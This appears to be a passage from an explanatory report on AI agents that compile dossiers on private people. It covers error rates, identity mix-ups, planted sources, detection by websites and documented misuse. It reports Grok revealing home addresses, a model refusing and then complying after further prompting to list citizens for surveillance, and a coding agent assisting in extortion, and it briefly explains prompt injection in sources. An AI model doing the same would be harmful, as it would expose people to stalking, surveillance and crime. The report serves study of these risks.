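Cheaper searches can also lead to investigations that nobody would otherwise have done. The BBC Eye team that built the Haystack system told the Reuters Institute that agents could do work the team might not otherwise have had time for. The same probably applies to private individuals, since usually nobody would search for them if a $16 search weren't available. According to 爱范儿, the researchers worry that better models and lower running costs will extend such investigations to many thousands of ordinary people.

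Agents save less money for anyone who has to verify the results. Reading a 12,800-word dossier at 240 words a minute takes an investigator about 53 minutes, which adds $64 to the agent's $100 before anyone has checked a claim. Checking the 96 facts in one of Chen and colleagues' profiles at a minute each would cost $115, about 40 times as much as producing them. A newspaper or a careful employer would have to pay for that work, but a stalker or a spammer could skip it and leave the person in the profile to deal with any mistakes.

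## What do automated profiles get wrong?

In the best automated profiles, a few statements in a hundred are false. But the profiles are so long that nearly all contain at least one false statement, and some of these errors could ruin a career. Employers and strangers usually can't spot them, though the person described usually can.

### Few false statements, but errors in nearly every dossier

Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers in the December 2026 trial by Paleka and colleagues found at least one mistake in their own dossier, which would be 86 of the 89 who completed the questionnaire. In a closer analysis of the material on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the statements were false, and nobody could say with confidence whether another 2% or so were true.

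These figures are compatible because one counts dossiers and the other counts statements. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the probability that a dossier of n statements contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 100 statements, this is about 95%. It reaches 97% at about 115 statements, and a 12,800-word dossier could easily contain more than that.

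The errors are not independent, since one bad source can produce several. If they always came in groups of three, a dossier of 100 statements would have one group on average, and about 37% of such dossiers would have no errors. But a dossier with one statement every 40 words would have 320 statements, and only about 4% of dossiers that long would have no errors. The two results are therefore consistent even if errors cluster.

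Most of the errors were minor, but 13% of the false statements the study assessed could have done serious harm, according to 爱范儿. A dossier of 320 statements would contain about ten false ones, and at that rate just over one of those, on average, could do serious harm. Many of the volunteers also worried about the exposure of true secrets, which is a separate problem.

In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. Anyone who knows the family would see the mistake at once. In another, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career. An employer who read it might choose another applicant, and the volunteer would never learn why.

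### What causes the errors

| Cause | Why the result looks right | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two people | The name, town or face matches | An age or date that can't fit both |
| Stale facts | The source really does contain the fact | A newer source |
| Wrong inferences | The underlying facts may all be true | Another explanation for the same facts |
| Invented or misread sources | The citation looks normal | Opening the source and reading it |
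| Planted content | The page matches the dossier exactly | Asking who published the page and why |

*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* has a detailed count of errors by cause, although its subjects were ten scholars and its purpose was to document the benefits of their research. Two members of staff independently reviewed 507 findings and opened the source for each one. At least one of them rejected 93 of the findings, for these main reasons:

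- The source was weak, such as a directory page offered as a scholar's profile (33).
- The finding fell short of the benefit it claimed (22).
- The scholar had played too small a part in the work (16).
- The finding had no source (8), or its link was broken or led to the wrong page (4).
- The finding was in the wrong category (8) or irrelevant (2).

Nearly half of the rejections were for problems with sources, so some of the rejected findings may still have been true. The study describes the four bad links as the closest the agent came to hallucination. Mistaken identity was not the main cause of any rejection, but identification was made easier because the agent started with each scholar's name, institution and any grant records held by the centre that had funded them.

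The agent did worse when a finding required more interpretation. Of the findings about career history, 3% were rejected by at least one reviewer, compared with 35% of those about benefits to the community. In one case, the agent treated an opinion article as expert testimony. A personal profile is probably also more reliable about where someone worked than about what kind of person they are.

Merging records about different people can produce a serious false accusation, even when each record is true. The technology news site Techdirt describes a 2026 German case about Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, which had linked two publishers to scams. A Munich court found that the AI had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that were in none of the linked sources. The same kind of mistake in a profile of a private individual could attribute somebody else's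 criminal record to them.

People make this mistake too, especially with relatives, who may look alike and share a surname and home town. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced a photograph shared as a picture of a criminal defendant and found that it showed his brother.

Stale facts are harder to catch by opening the source, because the source supports them. They can also lead to worse errors when an agent reasons from them. In one of the December dossiers, the agent compared the dates of two relationships and concluded that they had overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed this. If an old page had made the first relationship seem to last a year longer than it did, the same comparison could have led the agent to infer an affair that never happened.

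An agent can also mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of dishonesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of the prizes people list are real, and that a search finds a record of 70% of the real ones and none of the false ones. If the search finds no record of a prize, there is still about an 85% chance that the prize is real. Many clubs and small employers leave few records online, so failing to confirm an achievement is weak evidence that it is exaggerated.

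*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes similar accusations against scientists. An audit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined 659 astrophysics papers in detail and reported 872 "major errors". A computational astrophysicist then looked at a few of them. The first concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. He considered the claim perhaps generous but supported by evidence, even though he had co-written a paper that criticized it. He checked too few accusations to establish how many were wrong, but an expert could quickly see problems that the audit had missed.

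### How one wrong page affects the rest

An agent that accepts the wrong profile page early on can describe the wrong person in detail. In the scholar study, for example, the agent automatically collected publications for whichever author it had matched to the scholar. The reviewers didn't check the publications one by one, so the accuracy of the whole list depended on that match.

Suppose an agent looking for Tom, the leek grower, accepts the profile of another Tom, who runs a pub two towns away. It then searches for the pub and finds pages about a licensing dispute, a former wife and an unpaid debt. These pages agree with one another because they all describe the pub landlord. A later check for contradictions may not catch the mistake, since the landlord's pages now outnumber the leek grower's. The agent might even remove the correct fact that Tom grows leeks because it doesn't fit the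 rest of the profile.

An average error rate can hide dossiers that describe the wrong person. In 100 dossiers of 100 statements each, a 3% error rate could mean three false statements in every dossier, or three dossiers that are entirely about somebody else. The December trial was closer to the first case, since nearly every volunteer found an error but most statements were true. The agent also started with enough information to rule out namesakes.

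Searches that start from less reliable information may produce the second kind of error more often. For example, a mistaken face match in the experimental Clearview tool that Lacsina describes could lead the user to the wrong person's home.

Someone with little time to check a dossier should start with the pages that establish who it is about, because an error there does the most damage.

### Sources that someone has manipulated

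People deliberately plant some of the false statements that end up in a dossier. For example, a former partner might post a false accusation under an invented name, and an agent might find it years later. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) distinguishes such manipulation from hallucination, which is unintentional.

Dekens is mainly concerned with prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a page or file for the AI tool that reads it. The instructions might tell the tool to leave out a name or to treat the source as reliable, and a human reader may never see them. The source can then mislead an investigator by influencing the software that selects what the investigator sees, without having to persuade the investigator directly, as ordinary deception requires.

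Dekens describes a "clean summary problem", in which an AI tool reduces a hundred pages of posts and documents to a tidy list of people, dates and connections. The tool may have omitted the one post that contradicts the rest, and the investigator can't tell this from the summary. The team may then spend days researching the wrong person. Dekens argues from professional experience and doesn't measure how often this happens.

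Developers can reduce the risk. In the scholar study, a small model read the raw web pages and passed only the relevant content to the larger model that planned the searches and wrote the dossier. This limits what hidden instructions can reach, but they can still mislead the small model. The filtering also doesn't protect against ordinary lies on a page.

Comparing sources works better against ordinary lies, as long as other sources cover the same detail. The planted details in the decoy test described earlier included a changed birth year and home town, but an invented girlfriend was the one that made the agent do extra work. A false birth year conflicts with other records, but few people have a public list of everyone they have dated, so a false relationship is harder to rule out.

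The agent correctly concluded that this volunteer was obscuring their trail, but many people have an old profile that lists the wrong town or a job date that's off by a few months. An agent that treated these errors as deliberate would accuse people of deceit when they had only failed to update a web page.

### How human investigators limit mistakes

Human investigators have made some of the same errors with worse consequences. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit tried to identify the bombers from photographs of the crowd. They wrongly named several people, including a student who had been missing for weeks. His family received abusive messages while still searching for him, and Reddit later apologized.

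Many people repeated the student's name, which made the identification look better supported than it was. Professional methods require independent corroboration to guard against this. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If the second copied the first, the chance of error remains 10%, no matter how many other pages repeat the claim.

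Police and military analysts also grade their sources, commonly with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. An honest neighbour repeating a rumour would rate well on reliability but poorly on credibility. The scholar-profiling agent has a simpler rule, with a preferred source for each type of finding, such as the funder's record for a grant. About 84% of its findings cited a funder's record, a publication or trial record, or the scholar's institutional page.

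Investigators also document the chain of evidence, so that someone else can trace each conclusion back to its source. An agent can record this more easily than a person, and the scholars' reviewers saw a source and the agent's reasoning beside each finding. But the record is useful only if the sources hold up, and in the second trial by Chen and colleagues, three in ten of the agent's links did not.

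These safeguards take time, which partly explains why careful investigators write shorter reports. An agent could also follow stricter rules, but it would then presumably omit more true facts along with the false ones.

If ten employers run the same agent on the same applicant, all ten may receive the same false accusation, and any who compare results will take the agreement as confirmation. Two human investigators are likely to make different mistakes, so a second opinion from another investigator is useful.

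### Do readers check a long, fluent dossier?

Both press accounts of the December trial warn that errors are easier to believe in a detailed and mostly accurate dossier. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because the volunteers were reading about themselves and already knew the truth. Nobody seems to have given strangers long and short versions of the same dossier and compared how carefully they check them.

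Evidence from policing suggests that human review misses some errors. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) notes that AI drafting can introduce errors into police reports even when officers review them. An officer has usually seen at least some of the events in the report, and so should be better at spotting mistakes than someone reviewing a profile of a stranger.

Large professional firms have also published AI errors. Moon (2026), in *Report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*, describes an investigation into a paper from the accounting firm KPMG. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* covers hallucinations in PwC reports, which the Financial Times and others confirmed. Polished reports can reach the public with serious errors, but these cases don't show that the polish was to blame, since the firms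 may have done very little checking.

The reviewers in the scholar study opened the sources, but they spent a median of only 14 minutes per scholar. The median dossier had 44.5 findings, so they had about 19 seconds per finding. That may be enough to confirm that a page exists and names the right person, but it leaves little time to consider whether the page is out of date.

The two reviewers also disagreed fairly often. Both rejected 31 findings, and only one rejected another 62. Their agreement on what to reject scored 0.43, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study attributes most of the disagreement to different standards for what counted as a real benefit. Because nobody had planted known errors in the dossiers, the study can't show how many mistakes both reviewers missed.

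A reader who checks only part of a dossier may trust it too much. If three of its 100 statements are false, a reader who checks ten at random has a 73% chance of finding no errors, and one who checks 20 still has about an even chance. Checking the accusations first would be a better use of the time, because a false accusation can do much more harm than a wrong graduation year.

Software may eventually do more of this checking. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI models on finding errors in policy research papers. In early 2025 the best models found about 30% of the errors, and in July 2026 one model found 99% in papers with a single error each. If a checker did equally well on personal profiles, it would cut a 3% error rate to 0.03%, and a dossier of 100 statements would have about a 3% chance of containing an error.

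Profiles may be harder to check than research papers, though. A mistake in a paper often conflicts with the paper's own data or methods, but a profile of the wrong Tom can be consistent throughout. A checker would have to look for evidence outside the profile, and it could make the same identity mistake as the agent that wrote it. It would also need to avoid false alarms like those in the astrophysics audit, or people would have to spend their time reviewing its findings.

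## Who can notice that a profile is being compiled?

People usually can't tell that someone is compiling a profile of them, whether a human or an agent does the reading. Websites can often recognize an agent's visits, and a company that hosts the agent's model receives nearly the whole investigation, but neither normally tells the person being profiled. No published study appears to have measured how often anyone detects profiling by an agent.

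| Party | What it can see of a human investigator | What it can see of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person profiled | Nothing, unless a step triggers a notice or somebody mentions the inquiry | The same |
| Websites | Visits that look like any other reader's | Visits that often look automated |
| Search provider | Searches from one browser or account | Searches in quick succession, sometimes under an AI company's account |
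| Data broker | The customer's account and the records bought | The same |
| Internet provider or employer's network | Names of the sites visited, mixed with other browsing | A burst of visits to dozens of sites, if the agent runs on that network |
| Model company | Nothing, unless the investigator uses an AI service | The request, the search results and the dossier, if it hosts the model |

### The person profiled

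Opening a public page sends a request to the website's server but doesn't notify the people mentioned on the page. If someone reads the parish newsletter that reports Tom's prize for leeks, the server may log the visit, but Tom can't see the log. An agent that works only from search results may not even contact the parish's server. Yu and colleagues note that automated profiling often happens without people's knowledge.

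People who run their own websites are a partial exception, because they may be able to read their site's logs. The agent built by Paleka and colleagues sometimes tried many possible web addresses to find unlisted parts of a site, which can leave a run of failed requests in the logs. But the owner would have to look for that pattern, and would still not know who caused it.

Tom is more likely to notice active steps. Some professional networks tell members who has viewed their profiles. A contact request appears in his account, and a password-reset attempt usually sends him an email. A public office may record who asked for a document about him or notify him of the request, depending on the country and the type of record. These notices work the same way whether a human or an agent triggers them, and Tom can rarely tell from them what the searcher wanted. He could easily assume that a stranger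 had triggered a reset email by mistyping a similar address.

Human investigators also talk to neighbours and former colleagues, any of whom might tell Tom about the investigation, while published agents mostly read web pages. If an agent can work out from those pages what an investigator would have had to ask a neighbour, it removes one of the steps most likely to alert Tom. The December 2026 trial can't show how often this happens, because its investigators weren't allowed to interview anyone either.

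Even a person who sees the finished profile may not be able to tell how the information was found. One volunteer in that trial wrote about a very personal finding that it was "unclear to me how it found it".

### The sites that hold the pages

Website operators have a better chance of noticing an agent. They can use fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor's software from behaviour such as how it sets up a connection, how it describes its browser, how quickly it requests pages, and how it types, scrolls and clicks.

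In 2026, three research groups built test websites and sent agents to them. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared how seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. People typed more slowly and less regularly than the agents, and moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next click. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements told the agents apart from people and from one another with an F1 score above 0.99. With only browser and computer characteristics, the score was 0.82.

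In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that combined behaviour with connection details and request timing. It correctly identified every visit by six agents, human users and older kinds of crawler. It was less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score only a little over 0.6 after the first three requests. The study included 30 runs per agent, or 180 in all, so even if the classifier had judged every run correctly, its true error rate on those agents could still be as high as about one in 60.

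A website doesn't necessarily need to watch a visitor for long to recognise an LLM agent. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) distinguished all six agents they tested from humans and from one another. They used only technical details available from a single request and did not analyse behaviour. But their human baseline came from their own computers, a small sample of the machines that ordinary visitors use.

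These results are strong for known agents under test conditions but are weaker evidence about profiling. The tests mostly used commercial products or popular open-source tools, while researchers built the profiling agents described earlier specifically for profiling. Wang and colleagues designed their classifier to choose among agents it was trained on, although they think some differences between agents and people may also hold for other agents.

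The tasks also differed from profiling, in which an agent mostly reads and so may give a site little typing or clicking to analyse. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task it had not been trained on, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser characteristics raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the same computers appeared in both training and testing, which probably made classification easier than it would be on a public website.

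Some agents voluntarily identify themselves. Their operators may publish the names and network addresses the agents use, or sign requests cryptographically through a system called Web Bot Auth, so that a site can verify who sent them. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free controls against AI bots from Cloudflare, which provides security for many websites, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents. That agent was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the controls probably recognized it because it had identified itself.

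Recognizing an agent is also much easier than recognizing that it is compiling a profile. AI bots made up 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures cited by Wang and colleagues, and many of those visits had ordinary purposes, such as answering a chatbot user's question. Fayolle and colleagues distinguish visits that answer users' questions from crawls that collect training data and from agents that browse more independently. A site that sorts its visitors correctly into these groups still doesn't learn why they came. If the parish newsletter names 60 people, a log entry for the page doesn't show which of them the visitor was interested in.

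A profile usually draws on sources from many sites, so each site's operator sees only a small part of the work. In the first trial by Chen and colleagues, both the human analysts and the best version of the agent cited about 13 to 15 sources per person. One investigation would not have caused unusual traffic on any of those sites.

A platform that hosts a pseudonymous account can observe more of the profiling, because an agent may need to read years of posts there to identify the owner. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* lists detecting automated collection among the possible countermeasures. Such detection is more likely to catch someone who collects data from thousands of accounts than someone who reads one.

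Old records can also reveal agent activity. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed agent activity from a web security service's public records months after much of it took place. The records were incomplete, and the researchers relied partly on OpenAI's confirmation to identify whose agents they were.

### What an agent's choices reveal

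A website's operator can learn more about an agent's purpose by offering the agent choices. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a November 2026 study, placed a link on pages that agents were likely to read. The link led to a site the researchers controlled, which listed several topics. An agent tended to open the topic closest to its task, and the site then offered narrower ones. After about six rounds, the researchers used the agent's choices to reconstruct what its user had asked.

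The tests covered four agents with three language models. For 500 questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the reconstructed concepts had an average F1 score of 0.89. In a second test, based on conversations with 26 user personas, the reconstructed facts about the users scored 0.80. The scores exclude cases in which the agent didn't follow the links far enough to leave a usable trail. That happened about 6% of the time in the first test and 17% in the second.

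In principle, someone with a personal website could use this method to learn whether a visiting agent was interested in their work or their family. But the study didn't include searches for people, and its conditions favoured the method because the agents browsed a saved copy of part of the web and the researchers put their links on pages that agents had visited early in preliminary runs.

The method also became less reliable as the number of options grew. In a single round with four options, the researchers correctly inferred the agent's interest in 93.8% of the cases where the agent responded. With 16 clearly different options, accuracy fell to 50%. The options were topics rather than people, so these results don't show how well a site could tell which of 60 parishioners an agent was looking for.

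The method mainly exposes the agent's user, which may matter to Tom if he wants to know who is asking about him. A list of the user's interests and circumstances could narrow the possibilities, but it wouldn't give him a name. A human reader's choice of links also reveals something about their interests, but the agents usually followed a new link if it seemed relevant to the task, whereas a person might have ignored it.

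### Search providers and data brokers

A search provider can see the name the searcher typed, which most websites can't. It may also receive the follow-up searches, which show how an investigation developed. A human investigator's searches usually come from one browser or account, but an agent's may come from an AI company or software developer that sends searches for many users, in which case the search provider may not know which user they were for.

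A search provider is unlikely to notice one profile being compiled. The research agents described earlier issued about 11 to 14 searches per job, and people look up names for many harmless reasons. At that rate, profiling 1,000 people would take about 11,000 to 14,000 searches, with a new name every dozen or so searches. A provider could look for that pattern, though a company checking its suppliers' directors might produce a similar one.

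Data brokers have less trouble identifying the customer, because someone has to open an account and pay. The broker can record which files that customer bought, whether a person or an agent placed the order. An agent might order faster, but no published trial has tested whether brokers notice the difference in speed. The person in the file generally has no account with the broker and doesn't receive a copy of the order. When companies resell the data, even the original broker may not know who ended up using it.

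### Internet providers and employers

When an agent runs on its user's own computer, the internet provider or employer that operates the network can see some of the agent's traffic. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visited 70 to 140 web domains per query, in bursts unlike human browsing. A human investigator might also visit dozens of sites, but over several hours and mixed with email and other work.

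An agent's web traffic is normally encrypted, so the network operator sees which sites the agent visits and when, but not the pages. Jeong and colleagues trained a model to guess the user's request from this information. By their own measure, it recovered over 73% of the requests' purpose and subject matter. From several sessions by the same user, it could infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

An employer might therefore be able to tell that an employee was using an agent to research somebody's court cases and property. It would be much harder to tell that the person being researched was Tom, because his name would normally be in the encrypted part of the request. The study used general research questions and invented users, so it doesn't show how well the method works on searches for people. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, its visits to websites don't cross the employer's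 network, and the employer sees only a connection to that company.

### The company running the model

A company that hosts an agent's model receives the user's request, the text the agent finds and the dossier the agent writes. The company can therefore hold evidence that would otherwise be scattered across many websites and a search provider. An investigator who works without AI leaves no comparable record with an outside company.

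After a crime, these logs might show when the search began, what the user asked for and which facts the agent supplied, for as long as the company keeps them. But an investigator first has to know which company to ask. Fingerprinting may eventually help. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the model behind an agent from what the agent does on a page. If the user reached the model through another firm's app, the model company may know only which firm it was, and the investigator would need that firm's records too.

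The model company has the best chance of noticing a profile while the agent is still compiling it. It can refuse requests or ban accounts, but it has to judge the user's purpose from text that may be ambiguous. A request for everything public about Tom could come from a stalker or from a cousin who has lost touch with him.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Its developer receives no record of the request or the dossier. Open-weight models were among the best performers in Wen and Li's tests, so the problem of missing logs is not limited to weak models. The search provider and websites still receive the agent's requests. The computer that runs the model may also keep records, but the person who did the profiling controls them.

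### No measured rate of detection

The published percentages measure how well researchers can recognize an agent or infer its user's request, not how often a profiled person finds out. Tom would learn of a profile from a website's operator only if the operator recognized the visitor as an agent, realized it was profiling Tom, and told him.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 90%, 5% and 5%. Tom would then hear about roughly one visit in 440. If an agent visited 13 sites and their responses were independent, he would have about a 2.9% chance of finding out. If sites always recognized agents, his chance would rise to only 3.2%. Better fingerprinting may therefore do little for the person profiled unless sites can also recognize profiling and have a reason to report it.

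Researchers could measure how often profiling is noticed by profiling consenting volunteers at an undisclosed time, then asking them, cooperating websites and search providers what they noticed. The December trial wasn't designed to measure this, since its volunteers had agreed to the search and then received the results. Counts of known incidents don't measure it either, because they omit profiles that nobody noticed.

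## Have AI tools exposed private people outside research?

Reporters have obtained ordinary people's home addresses from a chatbot, and AI companies have caught state-aligned groups using language models to profile hundreds of people. There is much less evidence of one private person using an agent against another, and nobody knows how common any of these uses are.

### Chatbots that gave out private details

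In February 2026, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, revealed the legal name and address of a performer who had long worked under a stage name. CyberScoop reported the case the next month, quoting what she had written to Grok on X. She said her legal name became public only after Grok "doxxed" her, and that other AI scrapers had since spread her details across the internet.

CyberScoop doesn't explain where Grok got the name. It may have come from a little-read record or from the model's training data, in which case practical obscurity had been protecting her. Her address has nothing to do with her public performances. Once other sites had copied the details, a correction by xAI alone could not make them obscure again.

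An earlier test shows that such a disclosure could take little effort. In December 2025, the technology site Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, as Harrison Dupré describes in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven a former home address, and four a correct work address. In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused only once.

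The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses. One answer included the names of several of a person's children. Other leading chatbots declined similar requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

Futurism tested only 33 names, so even if it had picked them at random, the share of people whose current address Grok would give out could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

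This test shows what any user could have obtained, but not what anyone did with it. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organization's AI incident monitor, classes the disclosures as a "realized harm". The entry counts the privacy breach itself as the harm, so it is not evidence that anyone later stalked or threatened the people concerned. Days before the test, Futurism reported that Grok appeared to have given the home address of a well-known media figure to X users who asked for it.

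Harrison Dupré acknowledges that Grok may only have been searching databases that already sell or display such records. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, likewise treats the problem as doxxing driven by data brokers. But those databases are crowded and hard to use, and many people don't know they are in them. Grok appeared to search them quickly and compare the results with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. It therefore added mostly convenience, which is enough to weaken practical obscurity.

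Chen and colleagues describe a case in which AI search tools gathered scattered information about students without their permission. The case drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments on social media. The researchers used a language model to help sort the comments by theme. Most of the relevant comments expressed direct concern. Many commenters felt helpless because details such as a name and a school were often already public, and the students could not stop a tool from combining them.

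Chen and colleagues write that this kind of aggregation leads to targeted doxxing and psychological distress. They have good evidence of how people reacted but weaker evidence of the harm itself, because they relied on what commenters reported. They also chose the case because it was popular, and the number of comments (2,159) doesn't measure the number of victims.

In related cases, they found that AI tools could still return details from deleted posts, including phone numbers. They reported the problems to the platforms involved. Some never replied and others only confirmed receipt. Two asked for more information, but only one indicated it intended to address the issue.

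### Tools aimed at a chosen person

Grok is a general chatbot, but other developers have built tools specifically to investigate people. 404 Media's *Developer Builds Tool That Scrapes YouTube Comments* describes a website that offers to find every comment a chosen person has left on YouTube. The site then uses an AI model to guess where the commenter lives, which languages they speak and what their politics are. The developer says the tool is for police, but anyone can sign up. This makes misuse easy, though it isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed.

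In August 2026, Antipov reported a case closer to an actual attack, citing research by the group Open Measures. Members of a far-right forum had reportedly discussed at least three AI doxxing tools since October 2025, and the researchers found finished reports on at least four private individuals. The developers had connected existing models to search services and collections of leaked data rather than training their own.

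Antipov's account is second-hand, so these details are unconfirmed. The claims about what the tools can do are even less reliable because they come from people promoting the tools. One developer said a tool could produce a complete dossier from a single request with almost no human help. Other members warned that the models invented details and mixed people up. Antipov doesn't report what happened to the four people.

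### Surveillance and organised crime

The most detailed evidence comes from AI companies' reports on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the case most like the research trials, an actor linked to Iran built an automated system around Anthropic's model Claude and used it to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The system started from an existing list of targets and added information from open sources. Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the profiles were or what the actor did with them.

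Other cases involved less automation or less open material. The table includes some from OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

| Who used the model | What they used it for | What is known of the result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A China-based religious affairs intelligence desk | Dossiers on religious leaders and private citizens, including birth dates, immigration dates and possible leverage | One operator ran four lines of work at once | Anthropic |
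| A Chinese police academy student | A report naming ten private citizens to intercept, question or watch | Claude first refused, then complied after further prompting | Anthropic |
| An actor aligned with the Chinese government | Profiles of Uyghurs and their contacts in Syria, drawn from monitored chat groups, then recruitment messages | The actor held conversations with some targets | Anthropic |
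| An operation linked to an Iranian opposition group | Profiles of people inside Iran, drawn from over 500 social media channels | The operation sorted people by age, city, politics and arrest history | Anthropic |
| Users apparently linked to Chinese government entities | Attempts to identify a petition's organizers and the funders of a critical X account | The model returned public information that included neither | OpenAI |
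| A China-based hacking group | Detailed information on specific individuals, including people in Pakistan | The group later included similar targets in a campaign | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| An unidentified hacking group | A search for email addresses and account credentials | The group soon sent phishing messages to all of those accounts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts involved, and Google disabled the hacking groups' accounts and other assets. Anthropic also shared information with authorities and other companies where it considered this appropriate.

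Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to write software for a national phone surveillance system in Mali. The system produces dossiers on phone numbers and runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. It relies on intercepted calls and messages, which are not open sources.

Several of the other operations combined public posts with government databases or material from closed groups. In these, the model often wrote code, translated or analyzed material, while people or other software collected the information. These operations are therefore good evidence that organizations use AI to profile people, but weaker evidence that agents do the searching.

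Sometimes a model has only a clerical role. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The description matched a site that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, not to find the information. The wider operation also used AI models running on its own computers, and OpenAI can't see what those contributed.

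The same report describes accounts, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States. One uploaded screenshots of a person's professional profile and had ChatGPT write an email tailored to that person's career. The emails resembled approaches by a foreign intelligence service, but OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had sent them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts that the company banned. One group asked for public information about a Chinese dissident and for comments insulting him. The model refused to write personal attacks. The other group asked the model to design a system to monitor posts by "key persons". The model gave general advice on storing data but no advice on collecting it.

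Criminals have used models to exploit stolen personal records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one who used the company's coding agent in a data theft and extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped break into networks, sort thousands of medical, financial and other records, and write ransom notes. It also drew up plans that included extorting individuals whose data the criminal had taken. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier to detect similar activity.

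That criminal used open-source tools to help choose which organizations to attack. But the sensitive facts came from the break-ins, so the people in the records could not have protected themselves by posting less.

Romance scammers get such facts from the victims themselves. OpenAI's February report describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on its targets, with an estimate of how much money to take from each. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time, but OpenAI could not verify that number.

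Google and Anthropic give different impressions of how much AI has changed this work. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed attackers gain capabilities that fundamentally altered the threat. Seven months later, Anthropic described a Chinese intelligence unit that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

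These accounts are compatible. A state that could already profile dissidents gains no new ability when a model writes the dossiers, but it can investigate more people with the same staff. The companies also observed different users, and Google's findings came from the last quarter of 2025, before most of Anthropic's cases.

### How common is it?

The known cases establish a minimum. Their relation to the true number is:

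Known cases = actual cases × share that someone notices × share of those that become public

Nobody has measured what share of cases someone notices, or what share of those become public. If both shares are half, ten public cases would mean 40 in total, and if both are one in ten, they would mean 1,000. A rise in published cases would not prove that exposure was becoming more common, because companies may have become better at detecting it or more willing to report it.

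Some kinds of case are also more likely to appear in the sources than others. Grok's replies on X are public, but a former partner's use of an agent at home can easily go unnoticed. Reporters can test a free chatbot far more easily than they can find a dossier that someone has compiled in private.

AI companies also choose which of their cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. OpenAI calls its 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". These reports are therefore more likely to include a state surveillance unit than someone spying on a partner, even if the latter is far more common.

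The companies have a commercial interest in showing that they catch abuse, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying logs. But some of the claims have outside support. For example, OpenAI found public posts and websites that matched parts of the operation described by the user with links to Chinese law enforcement. These matches make it more likely that the operation was real, but they don't help estimate how many others there are.

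It is even harder to tell how many people would have escaped exposure without AI. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found that violent extremists frequently used people-search websites, property records and the social media accounts of victims and their families to doxx people. A home address, phone number or email address was enough for their purposes. A determined person might have used the same methods to find many of the addresses that Grok gave Futurism.

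In most of the surveillance cases, some of the people in the dossiers would probably also have been profiled without AI. Anthropic notes that nearly all of the operators were targeting communities their governments had pursued before. Those governments had reason to pay for human analysts.

People who are investigated only because searches are cheap are among the least likely to appear in incident records. They have little reason to suspect that anyone is looking for them, and no AI company would consider a single search for one of them notable.

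## Do model refusals and other technical defences stop automated profiling?

No tested technical defence reliably stops automated profiling. In the most detailed refusal tests, one AI research product refused every request to profile a person, but the other 14 combinations of ordinary assistant and search mode refused none. Models built into a dedicated profiling agent refused 3% to 30% of the requests. Websites and individuals can make a profile shorter or more expensive to compile, though researchers have tested few of these methods.

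| Defence | Who applies it | Evidence against profiling |
|---|---|---|
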